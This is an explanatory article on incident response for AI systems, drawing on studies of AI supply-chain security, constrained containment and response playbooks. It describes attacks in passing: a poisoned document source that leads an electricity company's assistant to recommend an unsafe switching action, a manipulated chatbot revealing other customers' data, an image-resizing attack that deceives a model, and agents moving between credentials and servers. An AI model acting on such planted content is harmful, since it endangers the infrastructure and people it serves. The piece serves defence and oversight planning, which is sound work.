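In one hypothetical case, an electricity company's AI assistant helps staff diagnose faults. An attacker alters a document source the assistant consults, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. An operator short of time accepts the advice, straining neighbouring systems. Disconnecting the assistant would be sensible if staff can still work without it, but automatically disconnecting the equipment it advises on could spread the disturbance.

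The review also warns that automated protection systems can make a disturbance worse by reacting to each other. The evidence for this is thin. Thapa and colleagues coded only 23 of the 226 sources they retained as dealing with failures that spread between systems, compared with 157 on new attack and defence capabilities. But the possible damage is large enough to justify caution before anyone has measured how likely it is.

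According to *Constrained-Action AI Remediation*, the US standard NIST SP 800-82 already limits automated containment in industrial control systems to actions that operators have vetted, and IEC 62443 applies the same principle. The paper extends this to a language model, which can choose only from a fixed list of actions. Thapa and colleagues similarly recommend narrow permissions, a way to undo each change, and human approval for anything dangerous or irreversible. Under such a rule, software at the hospital could withdraw the chatbot's permission to change prescriptions, because doctors could still change them in the usual ways, but it shouldn't be able to switch off a system that controls ventilators.

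Someone also has to be responsible for the decision. Thapa and colleagues found that responsibility for approving model updates, choosing a fallback and contacting the supplier can remain unclear because cybersecurity, safety, privacy and purchasing rules all assign it differently. An approval step doesn't help if the approver can't understand the alert or has no authority over the supplier's model.

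### What developers say goes wrong

All of these systems depend on someone recognising a problem, and SOCs commonly learn about software flaws through CVE records. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) examined what developers of AI projects report before or without a CVE. They collected about 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and linked GitHub projects, and used a trained classifier to help pick out 312,868 that seemed to concern security. They then read a sample of 753 posts and sorted them into 32 kinds of issue and 24 kinds of solution.

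| Theme | Times an issue came up | Share of all issues | Times a solution came up |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 62% | 369 |
| External tools and services | 339 | 22% | 289 |
| Model | 164 | 11% | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 5% | 6 |

Developers seldom discussed remedies for some problems. These columns show roughly one solution for every 1.2 issues with external tools, one for every five with models and one for every 13 with data. Many of the remedies for models were workarounds, such as rewording a prompt, that left the model unchanged. The study doesn't report the share of problems that developers fixed, and it can't be calculated from these columns because one post may contain several issues and a solution from one theme may solve a problem in another.

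Only 320 of the 312,868 discussions, about one in a thousand, had a link to a CVE identifier. The other 99.9% are not all security problems that a team relying on CVEs would miss. Nguyen and colleagues count accidental failures as well as attacks, and their most common category is incompatible software that crashes or becomes unstable. Several discussions can also concern the same flaw, and some can concern a known flaw without mentioning its CVE number. When the researchers drew their sample, they also found that about 13% of the posts the classifier had selected were not about security.

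Such a team would still miss serious problems. According to one discussion, users of ComfyUI, an image-generation program, had exposed more than 1,000 installations to the internet by copying a command. In another, users of a Llama model reported receiving fragments of what might have been other people's data. Neither problem requires a flaw in a particular library version, so a scanner that matches versions against CVEs would not detect either. Developers also raised unsafe file loading 85 times. A CVE may cover one program that loads pickle files unsafely, but the format itself remains dangerous.

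Developers can also identify a compromised package faster than official channels. When attackers put cryptocurrency miners into packages of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition library, users noticed that the published package differed from the source code and worked out the problem in a public thread. A SOC that followed the discussion pages of its most important AI components could have acted on that thread.

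The study covers only open-source projects, and the researchers selected the models in January 2025, before many of the agents now in use existed. Problems with tools and permissions are probably more common today.

### Where ordinary playbooks fail

A playbook for a stolen laptop assumes that responders can find the cause, fix it and prove that the fix works. Microsoft points out that a model may respond differently when given the same prompt again, so one successful test proves little. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026), all at Deloitte Italy, give a fuller account in *When the Playbook Breaks*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance. They ask what a company would do if it discovered that someone had been manipulating its AI assistant for three weeks.

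The ordinary playbook runs into trouble at each stage:

- **Detection.** A chatbot that reveals another customer's data sends what the network records as a normal, successful reply. The SOC needs the prompts, answers, tool calls, document searches and user identities to see the problem.
- **Containment.** There may be no good off switch. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend graduated steps, such as removing an agent's access to one data source within minutes while the rest of the service keeps running.
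- **Investigation.** Responders have to reconstruct events from saved conversations, since running the prompt again may give another result. They should also ask what the manipulated session could have reached, in addition to what the attacker is known to have done.
- **Recovery.** A new prompt, filter or model version can change behaviour elsewhere, so the team has to repeat a standard set of tests before restoring the service.

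Keeping every conversation creates a new store of sensitive data. A hospital's logs would contain patients' details, so they would need tight access rules and a deletion date. Meghnagi and colleagues treat this as a reason to protect the logs rather than go without them. That seems right, because without the logs nobody could tell which patients an incident had affected.

### A separate system or new work for the SOC

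Some of this work fits poorly in a SOC. Many useful checks happen when a developer downloads a model or builds a release, before there is a running service to monitor. Judging whether a model has a backdoor, or whether a substitute gives safe medical advice, takes skills that many security analysts lack. A contamination probe that is barely better than guessing would add to an already overlong alert queue. These are good reasons to give an AI team its own tools, with the power to block a model before deployment.

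The attacks of 2026 are the strongest argument against keeping those tools entirely separate. October's malicious LiteLLM release had a valid signature, and the attack behind it started with a key that nobody had revoked. An AI team's console might have shown an approved gateway while the SIEM recorded its connections to litellm.dev. At Hugging Face, the agents moved between datasets, cloud credentials and ordinary servers. If two teams each saw half of such an attack, both could dismiss it, or one could restart a machine while the other was still copying its memory.

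Several companies favour extending existing security operations. Microsoft's June 2026 playbook gives investigators a way to reconstruct activity in its AI services, and TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* reports that security teams are already investigating such activity. Meghnagi and colleagues propose adding AI incidents to an existing response programme over 90 days, starting with an inventory and better logs. Even Cisco, which wants a new catalogue of threats, would share the information through STIX and TAXII, the standards security teams already use to exchange warnings. Microsoft sells SOC software and Deloitte sells advice on running such programmes, so both have a commercial interest in this approach. There appears to be no trial comparing the two arrangements.

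The developers' reports are consistent with this, since more than four-fifths of the issues concerned software, tools and services. Even a problem with a model can have an ordinary software fix. In one discussion of an attack that deceives a model with a specially resized image, developers proposed stricter checks on the program's input.

It would make sense for the AI team to test and score components, and for the SOC to receive only the results that may need a quick response. An exact match with a known malicious hash should raise an alert immediately. Weaker signs, such as a changed template or a new outside connection, could add points to the system's record, with an alert only when the total passes a limit. Some SOCs already use this approach, called risk-based alerting. Vendors report that it greatly reduces alerts, although Ndichu and colleagues found little independent evaluation.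 Risk-based alerting would also suit an attack like July's, which had many weak early signs.

The hospital would still have to decide who may take the chatbot offline at two in the morning. The SOC is more likely to have someone on duty, but that person probably can't judge whether the backup model gives safe advice. One workable rule would let the SOC switch off the chatbot without approval but require the AI team and a doctor to approve any replacement.
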